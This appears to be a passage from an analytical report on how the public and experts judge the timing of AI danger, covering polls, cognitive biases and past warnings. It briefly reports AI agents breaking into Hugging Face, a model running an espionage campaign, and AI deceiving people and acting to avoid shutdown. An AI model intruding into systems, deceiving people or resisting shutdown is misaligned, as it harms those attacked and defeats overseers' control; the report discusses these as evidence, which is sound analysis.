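margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n) × √D

where p is the share giving an answer, n is the number of people, and D is the design effect, which allows for the extra uncertainty when pollsters weight their sample to match the population. Annenberg's summer survey had 1,320 people and a design effect of 1.67, which gives a margin of about 3.5 percentage points. The gap between the lowest and highest figures in the table is 56 points.

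The highest figure comes from the mildest wording. Someone can be "somewhat concerned" that AI "could potentially" threaten humanity while thinking that it almost certainly won't. "High risk" is vague too, because it can describe an unlikely outcome. Most patients would call an operation with a 5% chance of death high-risk. None of the answers in the table specifies a time frame, so a person who expects extinction in 2200 could have given any of them.

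### When people expect the danger

Campaign groups published two American polls from autumn 2025 that asked how soon AI might be dangerous. For the first, Demand Progress' *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025), the Bullfinch Group questioned 2,000 adults online between 6 and 11 September. It found that 63% expected that AI could be used in dangerous ways "in the next few years", while 17% disagreed and 20% were unsure. Demand Progress is a progressive group that campaigns on technology, among other issues.

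This majority is weak evidence that most people think the danger is close, because the question is very easy to say yes to. Respondents were asked whether AI "could be used" dangerously, with examples ranging from developing nuclear weapons to "blackmailing users". The question sets no threshold for harm, so someone who expected only a few cases of blackmail should have answered yes. It roughly measures whether people expect AI to become capable of something dangerous, which is a much weaker belief than expecting many deaths.

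Another question in the same survey is more obviously slanted. Respondents chose between letting people harmed by faulty AI advice hold companies liable and having Congress shield the companies from such claims. The second option's example of harm was AI helping a person make or use chemical or biological weapons. Only 20% chose to protect the companies. A milder example would probably have produced a different result.

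The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for strict limits on advanced AI, published a more detailed survey. The firm Bryson Gillette interviewed 2,000 adults for it between 29 September and 5 October 2025. It asked when companies would develop "expert-level" AI, which performs as well as skilled people across many kinds of work, and "superhuman" AI, which far outperforms the best of them. The options ran from "already exists" to "never", with ranges such as one to two years and three to five years in between. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports that very few people chose "never" for either kind, and that people expected superhuman AI much later than expert-level AI.

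Before being asked about the risks of superhuman AI, survey respondents were told that many AI researchers believed it could follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks, yet few expected such a rapid transition. This is some evidence that a sponsor's description doesn't by itself determine the answers. But respondents were predicting when superhuman AI would arrive, and someone who expects it in 2035 may also expect it to be safe.

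The same survey asked about harm on a scale from 0 to 100. Half of respondents thought it very likely that advanced AI would cause significant harm to humanity "if developed without proper safeguards". Their answer has no deadline and assumes that proper safeguards are missing, so it cannot be compared directly with a forecast.

Only the 2026 forecasting panel put a threshold, a deadline and a probability in one question. Its public sample gave a 35% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. Spread evenly over the 24 and a half years after the survey, that comes to

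1 − (1 − 0.35)^(1 ÷ 24.5) ≈ 1.7% a year

The median expert's 62% comes to about 3.9% a year by the same method. But the public may not think the risk is the same every year. People could expect most of it in the next five years or in the 2040s, and a single figure for 2050 doesn't show which.

### More alarmed, but expecting less harm

The public's answers seem to conflict. In the same few weeks of spring 2026, 27% of American voters polled by The Argument said AI would probably cause extinction, while the panel's public sample gave barely a one-in-three chance to an event that might kill as few as 50 people.

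Much of this conflict comes from comparing 27%, which is a share of people, with 35%, which is a probability. Suppose 27 people in a group of 100 think extinction is likely. To be consistent, they must also give the smaller event a high probability. But if the group's median answer is 35%, it stays at 35% whether those 27 people say 60% or 99%.

The difference between public and specialist opinion is harder to explain. In University College London's survey of AI researchers, 87% said that AI's benefits outweigh or balance its risks, and few named extinction as their main worry. In Quinnipiac's poll, only 34% of Americans expected AI to do more good than harm in their daily lives. Yet the specialists on the forecasting panel thought serious harm by 2050 was much more likely than the public did.

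One explanation is that people reasonably worry more about a small chance of losing everything than about a large chance of losing a little, so their worry doesn't show how likely they think an outcome is. In the ABC News poll, 33% saw a high risk of human extinction and almost the same share, 34%, saw a big chance that AI would make everyday tasks easier. AI already makes everyday tasks easier for many people, so it is hard to believe that Americans think the two outcomes are equally likely. Some respondents probably used the questions to show how much they dislike AI.

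People may also have different harms in mind. When Annenberg asked about AI's effects over the next ten years, 69% expected a negative effect on privacy and data security, 61% on children's safety online and 58% on jobs. In Chapman University's April survey of American fears, 51.9% of 1,221 adults were afraid or very afraid that AI would harm politics, and 49.7% that it would harm the economy, according to Stoxos' *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη μπήκε για πρώτη φορά στους 10 μεγαλύτερους φόβους* (2026). All of these harms could happen gradually, without any single event that kills 50 people or does $100 billion of damage, so someone who expects them can be very alarmed and still give 35%.

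Unfamiliarity with numbers is a weaker explanation for the low estimates. Many people rarely state their beliefs as percentages, and they may not realise how low a threshold of 50 deaths is. The specialists, who most often had infrastructure errors and cyberattacks in mind, may have found it easier to think of ways to reach it. But half the respondents to the Future of Life Institute's survey chose high values on a numerical scale, so the format alone does not make people give low answers. A pollster could test whether people underestimate how easily the threshold could be reached by showing half the sample a few examples, such as a hospital system failing during a heatwave, and checking whether that half gave higher estimates.

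The summer's incidents also cannot explain why the public's estimate differs from the specialists'. Both groups answered in the same three weeks, and the panel closed on 10 June, a month before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The incidents may have raised the public's estimate since then, so it would be a mistake to treat 35% as the public's view in the autumn. Asking the public the same question again would show how much their estimate has changed.

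The most convincing explanation is therefore that the public worries about a wide range of harms, including a few that are terrible but very unlikely, while the panel asked about one narrow kind.

### Whether knowledge reduces worry

The polls give conflicting evidence on whether a better understanding of AI would make specialists calmer than the public. Bryson Gillette quizzed its respondents on what AI could already do. Among the quarter with the highest scores, 67% thought that AI without proper safeguards was very likely to harm humanity, compared with 30% of those with the lowest. However, Bryson Gillette counted it as correct to say that AI can already deceive humans and take steps to avoid being shut down. People who already feared AI would have found those questions easier, so part of the link between knowledge and fear comes from the quiz itself.

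People who use AI more tend to worry about it less. In Annenberg's summer survey, 54% of people who had not used AI in the past month expected it to have a negative impact on the country, compared with 29% of heavy users. Chapman found a smaller difference in fears about politics, which were reported by 46% of weekly users and 55% of people who never use AI. Using a chatbot may reduce people's worry, or people who distrust AI may avoid it. Either way, people's comfort with a chatbot is weak evidence about whether someone could misuse a more capable one.

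### AI as a voting issue

Worry about AI has not made it a priority for most voters. In The Argument's poll, only 6% put it among their two most important issues, while 25% of all voters thought extinction likely but did not put AI in their top two.

If 27% of voters thought extinction likely and 25% thought so without making AI a priority, about 2% thought it likely and put AI among their top two issues. That is roughly 7% of the voters who expected extinction, compared with between 5% and 6% of everyone else. These figures are approximate because of rounding, but believing that AI will probably kill everybody seems to have made almost no difference to whether voters ranked it as a top issue.

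Jain argues that the danger remains theoretical to people until they see its effects in their own lives. He compares it with abortion in America, where polls did not show how badly the end of Roe v. Wade would hurt Republicans until it happened. Annenberg's results fit this argument. Between its two surveys, opposition to new local data centres rose from 49% to 61%, while expectations about AI's effect on the country hardly changed. Data centres are noisy and visible, and local politicians can refuse to allow them.

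The headline's claim that voters "don't care" goes too far. The question limited people to two issues, so the results leave out anyone who would put AI third. Most Americans also see neither party as better at handling AI, according to AP, which gives them little reason to vote on it. When people can rate each issue separately, about eight in ten say it is extremely or very important that the government keep AI under human control. But that format can overstate concern, because people can call everything important. About as many said the same about protecting workers, and most also rated the environment and economic growth as highly important.

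The Argument's poll came before the Hugging Face intrusion and the September warnings, so the 6% may be out of date. Most Americans noticed the warnings, with 69% telling Reuters/Ipsos that they had followed the news about AI companies calling for a slowdown. But voters' top priorities for the midterm elections of 3 November were still the economy, healthcare and the Iran war, according to Gallup (Saad, 2026, *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*).

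Some activists expect this to change by the next presidential election. Hart Research surveyed 3,011 likely Democratic primary voters in six early-voting states between 26 October and 3 November. Of these, 91% wanted the party's candidate to have a plan for AI, and 88% wanted a promise to pass a comprehensive AI law in the first year. Democratic strategists and campaigners saw the results at a meeting organised by Who Decides, a group that supports regulation, and one of the organisers said they left convinced that 2028 would be the "AI election". The poll is weak evidence for that, because almost any voter will say that a candidate should have a plan for a serious issue, and the percentages do not show whether anyone would choose an AI plan over one for healthcare.

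### Outside the United States

Nearly all of this evidence is American. One exception is an online poll from 3 to 6 November 2026, in which Russian Field and Naked Science asked 1,800 adults in Russia whether fears of AI escaping human control were justified or exaggerated. About 18% said the fears were definitely justified, 41% said they were more justified than not, and 31% said they were exaggerated.

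Worry about losing control of AI is therefore not confined to America, where most of the warnings came from. But the age pattern in Russia is the reverse of the American one. In Russia, 68% of people over 60 found the fears justified, compared with 49% of those under 30. In America, Annenberg found that 47% of people under 30 expected AI to have a negative impact on the country, compared with 30% of those 65 or older. The questions differ, so the comparison is rough, but it is a good reason not to assume that other countries think as America does.

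From March to October 2025, Gallup asked people in more than 100 countries to name the most important problem facing their country. AP's *Americans are exceptionally anxious about their political system, new Gallup polling shows* (2026) reports that about a third of Americans named politics and government, and that 57% of adults in Ireland named the economy or the cost of living. This survey is broader than the others but provides little information about AI. The polls on when AI will become dangerous and on how it ranks against other issues cover only the United States.

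### What "public discussion assumes" can mean

No poll has asked a representative sample when they expect an AI disaster, so there is no basis for saying that the public assumes one is a few years away. The Bullfinch survey comes closest, but its 63% could include people who expected nothing worse than blackmail.

The assumption that disaster is near appears in the news, where prominent warnings in September 2026 put the danger to all of humanity within one to ten years. Most Americans have heard these warnings and find them worrying, but only a minority say they believe the worst of them. When researchers asked a sample of the public for the probability of a defined event, the public's estimate was a little over half the experts' figure.

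If the specialists are right, the public is too relaxed about an AI error or cyberattack that kills 50 people or costs $100 billion. But the 27% of voters who think extinction is likely are far more pessimistic than the median expert, who gave a 10% chance of a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity by 2100, even if AI progress is rapid.

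## Why the timing of the danger is misjudged

People can misjudge the timing of AI's dangers in either direction, and commentators explain the two mistakes differently. Those who think the danger is closer than it seems mostly blame habits of thought, while those who think it is farther away mostly blame the motives of the people who warn about it. Psychologists have tested a few of these explanations in experiments, but many are asserted without evidence.

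### Underestimating exponential growth

The most common explanation for underestimation is exponential growth bias, the tendency to guess too low when something grows by a constant percentage. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Empiricists vs Extrapolators* attributes people's repeated surprise at AI's progress to "exponential blindness". *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) also warns that society may underestimate how fast and disruptive the change will be.

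In the classic 1975 experiment, the psychologists Willem Wagenaar and S. D. Sagaria showed people a rising series of numbers and asked them to predict a later one. A 1977 follow-up, *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, used the series 3, 7, 20, 55, 148 over five years. Each number is about 2.7 times the one before, so the series should reach about 22,000 five years later.

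According to *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data*, people in these experiments behaved as if the growth factor were constant but much too small. If the true factor is e^b, they used roughly e^(βb), with β typically below 0.2. For this series b is 1, so even with β at 0.2 they would predict

148 × e^(0.2 × 5) ≈ 400

The correct answer is about 55 times as high. Even a straight line through the last two points would reach about 610.

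People do better when they hear how long something takes to double. Schonger and Sele (2021), in *Intuition and exponential growth*, gave 227 students at Swiss universities an imaginary epidemic that began with 974 cases. The students had to guess, without a calculator, how many cases there would be after 30 days. Some learned the daily growth rate and others the doubling time:

| Growth | Correct answer | Median guess from growth rate | Median guess from doubling time |
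|---|---|---|---|
| 9% a day, doubling every 8 days | about 13,000 | 5,000 | 15,000 |
| 26% a day, doubling every 3 days | about 1 million | 15,000 | 256,000 |

More than four in five students expected the others to guess too low, yet they guessed too low themselves despite knowing about the bias. Researchers often report AI's progress as a doubling time, which should reduce the bias among their readers. But when growth was fast, the typical guess was still only a quarter of the right answer.

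The bias can also affect which precautions people support. In *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (2020), Lammers, Crusius and Gast asked Americans to estimate coronavirus cases over the previous five days. Participants underestimated the growth by 45.7% on average. In two further experiments, the researchers corrected the mistake, once with a three-sentence explanation and once by having people estimate the growth in steps. Both corrections increased support for social distancing.

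There is less evidence about AI itself. *Unaware and Unaccepting* (Meikle and Bonner, 2024) describes two experiments with several hundred Americans. According to the University of Kansas article *People underestimate AI capabilities due to 'exponential growth bias,' study finds*, participants underestimated AI's capabilities. They also rejected the unpleasant implications of rapid progress, even when they had predicted the growth rate themselves. The second finding is more convincing because it shows that people's beliefs conflicted with one another. We can't yet say that a low guess about AI's capabilities is wrong, because nobody knows what AI will be able to do in twenty years.

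The bias explains underestimation of AI only if AI's progress is exponential. Ge, Bastani and Bastani dispute this in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026). They fitted an S-shaped curve, which rises steeply and then levels off, to METR's data and found that the steepest point had already passed. They use this result to show that exponential forecasts are fragile, and don't claim to have a rigorous forecast of their own. The warning is fair, because the early part of an S-curve looks exponential. But their paper came out in February 2026, and in May AISI found that the newest models had beaten its trend for cyber tasks by a wide margin, which is hard to reconcile with a general slowdown.

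People who avoid the bias can still be wrong about danger. *The economic alignment problem* extends a seven-month doubling time to 2030 and concludes that AI will be roughly 5,000 times more capable than GPT-4. Even if that is right, the risk of a biological attack would not grow 5,000-fold while laboratory work remained a bottleneck.

Forecasters' record is mixed too. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes how experts underestimated AI for more than a decade, but AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that forecasts for 2025 were about right on test scores and too high on public attention.

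### Disasters that nobody remembers

People often judge how likely an event is by how easily they can remember an example, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has argued for two decades that advanced AI could destroy humanity, applied this to global disasters in his 2008 essay *Cognitive Biases Potentially Affecting Judgment of Global Risks*. People on flood plains, for example, tend to prepare for floods like the ones they remember. Dams prevent the small floods, so residents feel safe and take fewer precautions, and the rare flood that gets past the dam does much more damage.

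Yudkowsky argues that people will tend to underestimate the likelihood of human extinction because nobody can remember one. There is good experimental evidence for the availability heuristic, the tendency to judge how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind, but its effect on beliefs about AI is Yudkowsky's inference. Polls only partly fit that inference. Americans rate hacking, which is familiar, as a greater risk than extinction, yet a third of them see a high risk of extinction.

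Yudkowsky (2017) adds a social explanation in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*. In a 1968 experiment, Bibb Latané and John Darley had students fill in a questionnaire while the room filled with smoke. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time, but those sitting with two actors who pretended not to care responded only 10% of the time. Five of the eight groups of three real students did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough. If each student had been as likely to respond as a student alone, about 98% of groups would have reacted.

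Each student apparently tried to look calm and took the others' calm as a sign that nothing was wrong. A fire alarm solves this problem because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving. Yudkowsky argues that there will never be such an alarm for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. He expects every sign that it is near to be open to dispute, like smoke coming from under a door.

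Yudkowsky doubts that experts will see AGI coming. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he produced one. At a conference where most of a panel agreed that AGI was very far off, Yudkowsky asked the panelists to name the least impressive thing they were confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them made tentative suggestions.

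These examples show that a confident "not soon" can be badly wrong, but Yudkowsky chose inventions that arrived early. People have expected practical fusion power for decades, and it has not arrived. He accepts that some who said "fifty years" were right, so his argument is a better case for being very unsure about dates than for expecting early ones. One reader of the essay compared the situation to rolling a twenty-sided die until it lands on 1. The expected wait is always another 20 rolls, even just before the 1 comes up.

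Another reader pointed out that people obey fire alarms because they have practised drills since childhood. Governments and companies could similarly agree in advance what to do when a particular warning sign appears, which is roughly the purpose of AI companies' danger levels.

Events in 2026 partly support Yudkowsky. The Hugging Face break-in and the warnings from inside AI companies did not produce agreement about the danger, which the president called a hoax. But fear of looking foolish no longer seems to be the main obstacle, since nearly three-quarters of Americans told a pollster they were concerned about human survival. Yudkowsky's essay is also about AGI, whereas people may find it easier to agree on signs of ordinary misuse, such as a rise in foiled plots or an attack that shuts down several hospitals.

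### Judging AI by old models

The legal scholar Richard Susskind complains of "irrational rejectionism", in which critics dismiss systems they have never seen in action. Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Ethics* quotes him as saying that people who criticise ChatGPT often turn out not to have used it. A related mistake is to try one model and assume for years afterwards that it represents AI.

Yudkowsky thinks experts misjudge the timing because they know how hard it is to get results with today's tools and don't allow for better ones. He estimated in 2017 that a single student could do in a week what their whole field could barely do about five years earlier.

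Impressions of AI go out of date quickly. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July 2026, failed every attempt at AISI's Zero Energy test. GPT-6 Astra, released in September, succeeded in every completed attempt, so anyone judging by the July model would have been wrong within two months. These results do not show how many people judge AI by old models. Claims about that remain untested, but a survey could test them by asking people which model they last used and what they think the best one can do.

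Using AI a lot doesn't seem to make people more alarmed about it. In Annenberg's survey, heavy users were less negative about its effect on the country than people who had not used it. New models are also not necessarily more dangerous than older ones. In Anthropic's trial with biologists, plans made with Claude Opus 4.6 had more critical failures than those made with the older Opus 4.5.

### Unfamiliarity with the arguments

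Some researchers may think the danger is distant because they have never studied the case for worrying. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, mostly academics, to test this. He asked how well they knew certain ideas from AI safety research and how much they agreed with statements such as "AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about". He defined AGI as AI that is better at science and engineering research than the best human scientists.

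On that question of timing, 42% agreed. Many were also unfamiliar with ideas that safety researchers consider basic. One is instrumental convergence, the theory that AI systems with different goals would tend to seek some of the same things along the way, such as avoiding being switched off. Some 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name, and 21% knew it fairly well or well. (The paper's abstract wrongly presents the 21% as everyone who had heard of it.)

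Experts who knew the idea better were less likely to think that people overstate catastrophic risks, but the correlation was weak (−0.23), with familiarity accounting for roughly 5% of the variation in that opinion. Another result looks stronger. Among experts who knew about scalable oversight (ways of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that we can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the other experts.

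Neither result shows that learning the arguments makes people worry. People who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety, and some make it their job. About ten of the 111 participants were safety researchers, who knew the vocabulary and were much more worried than everyone else, so they may account for much of the correlation. Only about 10% of the people Field emailed took part, and those interested in the subject may have been more likely to reply.

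Field also ran a small experiment, randomly giving each expert one of four short texts, including an argument for concern by the computer scientist Stuart Russell and a news article that did not mention AGI. Opinions barely changed. Only 87 people remained at that stage, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect, and five minutes of reading teaches little. But the result does not support the idea that experts would change their minds if they heard the arguments.

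Some sceptics also know the subject very well, so unfamiliarity cannot explain their doubts. War on the Rocks criticises the biologists Claus Wilke and David Bellamy for dismissing AI's biological risks, but describes both as AI experts with experience designing synthetic viruses.

### Three earlier warnings

People may also discount today's warnings because they remember earlier ones that seemed not to come true. Whether that is reasonable depends on what the earlier warnings claimed. Three of the best known date from 2018, 2019 and 2023. They are not independent, because Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, co-wrote the 2018 report and the 2019 paper that introduced GPT-2, and gave the 2023 testimony.

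#### The 2018 report on malicious use

In February 2018, 26 researchers from universities, think tanks and OpenAI published *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*. They considered technology that already existed or was plausible within five years, and described the attacks they expected soon if nobody built adequate defences. They thought AI would make existing attacks cheaper and new ones possible, and make attacks more precisely targeted and harder to trace. Their examples included personalised phishing emails, imitation voices, fake videos, swarms of drones and an imagined case in which a cleaning robot carries a bomb to a finance minister.

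Some of this happened within five years. In March 2022, for example, a crude fake video showed Ukraine's president telling his soldiers to surrender. The larger cases came later, including the Slovak election recording of 2023, the espionage campaign run mostly by Claude in 2025, and the $893 million in AI-related losses reported to the FBI for that year. No assassination like the one with the cleaning robot appears on the public record.

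The report was therefore right about the main kinds of attack, but somewhat early if read as predicting widespread harm by 2023. However, its five-year horizon covered the technology, not the harm, and it gave no probabilities or thresholds. This makes its forecast hard to prove wrong, which limits how much credit it deserves.

#### The staged release of GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several paragraphs of plausible text, but released only a small version. It said people could use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others online, and produce spam or abusive posts in bulk. OpenAI did not say when this might happen, and it called its decision an experiment. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, by which time two graduate students had published their own copy. When it released the full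 model, OpenAI said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

GPT-2 did not lead to a wave of harm. Precautions can't explain this, because anyone could download the full model from November 2019. OpenAI's warning was a false alarm about GPT-2, but it was early about machine-written text in general. In 2026, a Chinese dating company used Claude, a far better model, to send over two million messages from invented people, which is what OpenAI had worried about.

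#### Amodei's Senate testimony

On 25 July 2023 Amodei told a US Senate subcommittee that AI could already supply some of the hard-to-find knowledge needed to make biological weapons, though incompletely and unreliably. Extending the trend, he saw "a substantial risk" that AI would fill in all the missing pieces in two to three years, between July 2025 and July 2026. Without suitable safeguards, this would enable many more people to carry out large-scale biological attacks.

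Amodei's claim was about capability, though it is easy to remember it as a prediction that attacks would happen, and none is known to have happened. The best evidence on capability is the Active Site trial, which took place just as the period his claim covered began. AI did not clearly help novices in that trial, and safeguards cannot explain the result, because the models had no filters. Most of the novices in Reflection's later planning trial also failed completely.

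The warning was at least early for novices and remains unproven for trained people. Anthropic's concern that Mythos 5 could help well-resourced attackers is the company's own judgement, and such attackers are a much smaller group than the "many more" people Amodei had in mind. He spoke of a risk, not a certainty, so the missed deadline doesn't prove that he was wrong to warn. But it is a reason to give less weight to future forecasts that date a biological threat by simply extending the trend.

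### Prevented harm and false alarms

When a warning leads to precautions and a year passes without a disaster, the precautions may have worked or there may never have been any danger, and we can't tell which from the lack of a disaster alone.

An invented example shows how little such a year can teach us. Suppose we think there is a 50% chance that a warning is sound, and that a real danger would cause a disaster within the year 80% of the time if nobody did anything. If nobody does anything and the year passes quietly, we should lower the 50% to about 17%:

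(0.5 × 0.2) ÷ (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 17%

Suppose that precautions cut the chance of a disaster from 80% to 10%. After a quiet year, we should lower our estimate only from 50% to about 47%. The more effective the precautions are, the less we can learn from a quiet year about whether they were necessary.

People still argue about the millennium bug, the fear that computers would fail when the year changed to 2000. Programmers spent years fixing software, and very little went wrong. The best evidence that some of this work was unnecessary is that countries that spent much less also had few problems.

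The same kind of comparison is possible for AI. GPT-2 became freely available and did little harm, so we know that model was not very dangerous. If companies consider a model too dangerous to release, but an open-weight equivalent is available for several years without an increase in foiled plots, the original fear was probably exaggerated. Without such a comparison, companies and sceptics can always disagree about whether safeguards prevented attacks.

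### Vivid stories

The availability heuristic can also make people overestimate a danger, because a film can be as easy to remember as a real event. Eileen Yam of the Pew Research Center told the podcast host Robert Wiblin that a notable share of people's written answers about AI mentioned *The Terminator* or *2001: A Space Odyssey*. A specialist interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* said that books about superintelligence contain wonderful stories that make the subject easy to talk about, but that the greatest risk may be elsewhere.

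Experiments support the idea that a good story can distort estimates. In 1982 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations the next year. They asked another group about a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by the same break. The second group gave the higher probability, although a break after an invasion can't be more likely than a break for any reason.

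A detailed account of how AI takes over, with dates and named companies, could mislead readers in the same way. Each added detail makes the story easier to imagine but less likely to come true exactly as told. Nobody appears to have tested how much this affects expectations about AI. The films don't give a date. Most polls find that Americans worry more about criminals who use machines than about machines that rebel, though the films may encourage the opposite.

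### What companies and campaigners gain

Many critics suspect that AI companies talk about catastrophe because it makes their products look powerful. War on the Rocks notes that some people dismissed company insiders' warnings as a marketing stunt, and critics said much the same about the warnings over GPT-2 in 2019. An opinion piece in the online magazine Undark questions why the people building AI are the ones raising the alarm, and suggests that drawing attention to a hypothetical threat costs companies much less than dealing with the harm their products already do.

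The companies do have this incentive, but the evidence that it explains their warnings is mostly circumstantial. They also have reasons to play down danger, since a frightening product may attract lawsuits and strict laws. OpenAI left several of its 2026 security incidents undisclosed for weeks, which a company seeking as much alarming publicity as possible would be unlikely to do. A company might still advertise its models' power while keeping quiet about its own carelessness. But the incentive can't explain why people with no AI product to sell, such as Geoffrey Hinton, give similar warnings.

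Campaigners also have an incentive to present the danger as close, because a group that raises money to prevent a disaster would find that harder if it said the disaster was fifty years away. Two campaign groups sponsored the surveys in which Americans seemed most convinced that AI would soon be dangerous, and some of the questions encouraged that answer. Academic writing can have similar faults. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found many bold claims with little support, including speculative calculations of catastrophe. Their review doesn't show that funding caused these faults.

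The critics also have interests at stake. In *Why Smart People Make Weak Arguments*, May thinks that writers, artists and academics condemn AI partly because it threatens their income and status, and therefore accept poor arguments against it. He offers no experiment to support this diagnosis, so it deserves no more weight than the marketing charge.

### Leaving out the failures

A more mechanical cause of exaggeration is that the press reports successes but not failures. A July 2026 headline announced that Kimi K3 had completed a simulated network attack, but the model had succeeded in only one of ten attempts. Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra, solved Zero Energy, and The Jakarta Post reported only the time of the newer model's fastest run.

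Suppose, with invented figures, that ten laboratories each give a model ten attempts at a task it completes 5% of the time. About four of the laboratories will see at least one success. If only those four publish, their reports will show an average success rate of about 12%, more than twice the true rate. If reporters then mention only that the model "can" do the task, readers won't learn any success rate.

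This explanation has better support than the accusations about motives, because anyone can compare a headline with the results behind it. Omissions matter more in biology than in cyberattacks, because failed laboratory work sets an attacker back much more than a failed intrusion does. They can also make the danger seem smaller, since the most careful criminals don't appear in the records of misuse.

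### Whether talk of catastrophe distracts from present harm

Critics also complain that warnings about a distant catastrophe make people neglect the harm AI already does. In 2023 *Nature* published an editorial urging people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar*, a 2024 reply, also cites a Washington Post article that called the existential danger "a purely hypothetical risk".

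Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the complaint in three online experiments with 10,800 people, most of them American. Participants read five headlines and short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, about present harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. Everyone then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, or how serious they would be.

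The headlines about extinction made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. The only evidence that they did came from the second experiment, in which people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That difference narrowly missed statistical significance after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons, and it did not appear in the larger third experiment. People rated present harms as more likely than existential ones regardless of what they had read.

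This is good evidence against the claim that alarming news makes ordinary readers forget about present harm, but it is less informative about politics. The experiments measured opinions straight after one short reading, while critics also worry about how legislators spend their time, which research gets funded, and what newspapers cover over several years. Because money and time are limited, warnings about extinction could still draw them away from present problems, even if readers remain concerned about those problems. Hoes says only that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones, according to the University of Zurich.

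### Explaining a belief is not refuting it

These explanations describe why people might hold a belief, but none of them shows that the belief is false. A person who can't picture exponential growth may still be right that a biological attack is decades away, because laboratory work is hard. A company that wants publicity may still have built a model that can break into a well-defended network.

A motive does affect how much a warning should count as evidence. In terms of odds,

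odds after the warning = odds before × P(warning if the danger is real) ÷ P(warning if it is not)

If a company would warn of a danger 90% of the time when it is real and 45% of the time when it isn't, the warning doubles the odds that the danger is real. If the company would warn 90% of the time in both cases, the odds stay the same. So even a completely self-interested warning gives us no reason to lower our estimate of the danger; it leaves the estimate unchanged. The same applies to reassurance from people who would lose money or status if AI turned out to be powerful.

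A company's motives for calling its model dangerous matter much less once the model has been independently tested. OpenAI had several possible reasons to call GPT-6 Astra a critical cyber risk, but AISI then watched the model take over a demanding test network in every completed run. Companies' claims about biological weapons have had no comparable outside check, so their motives for making those claims still matter.
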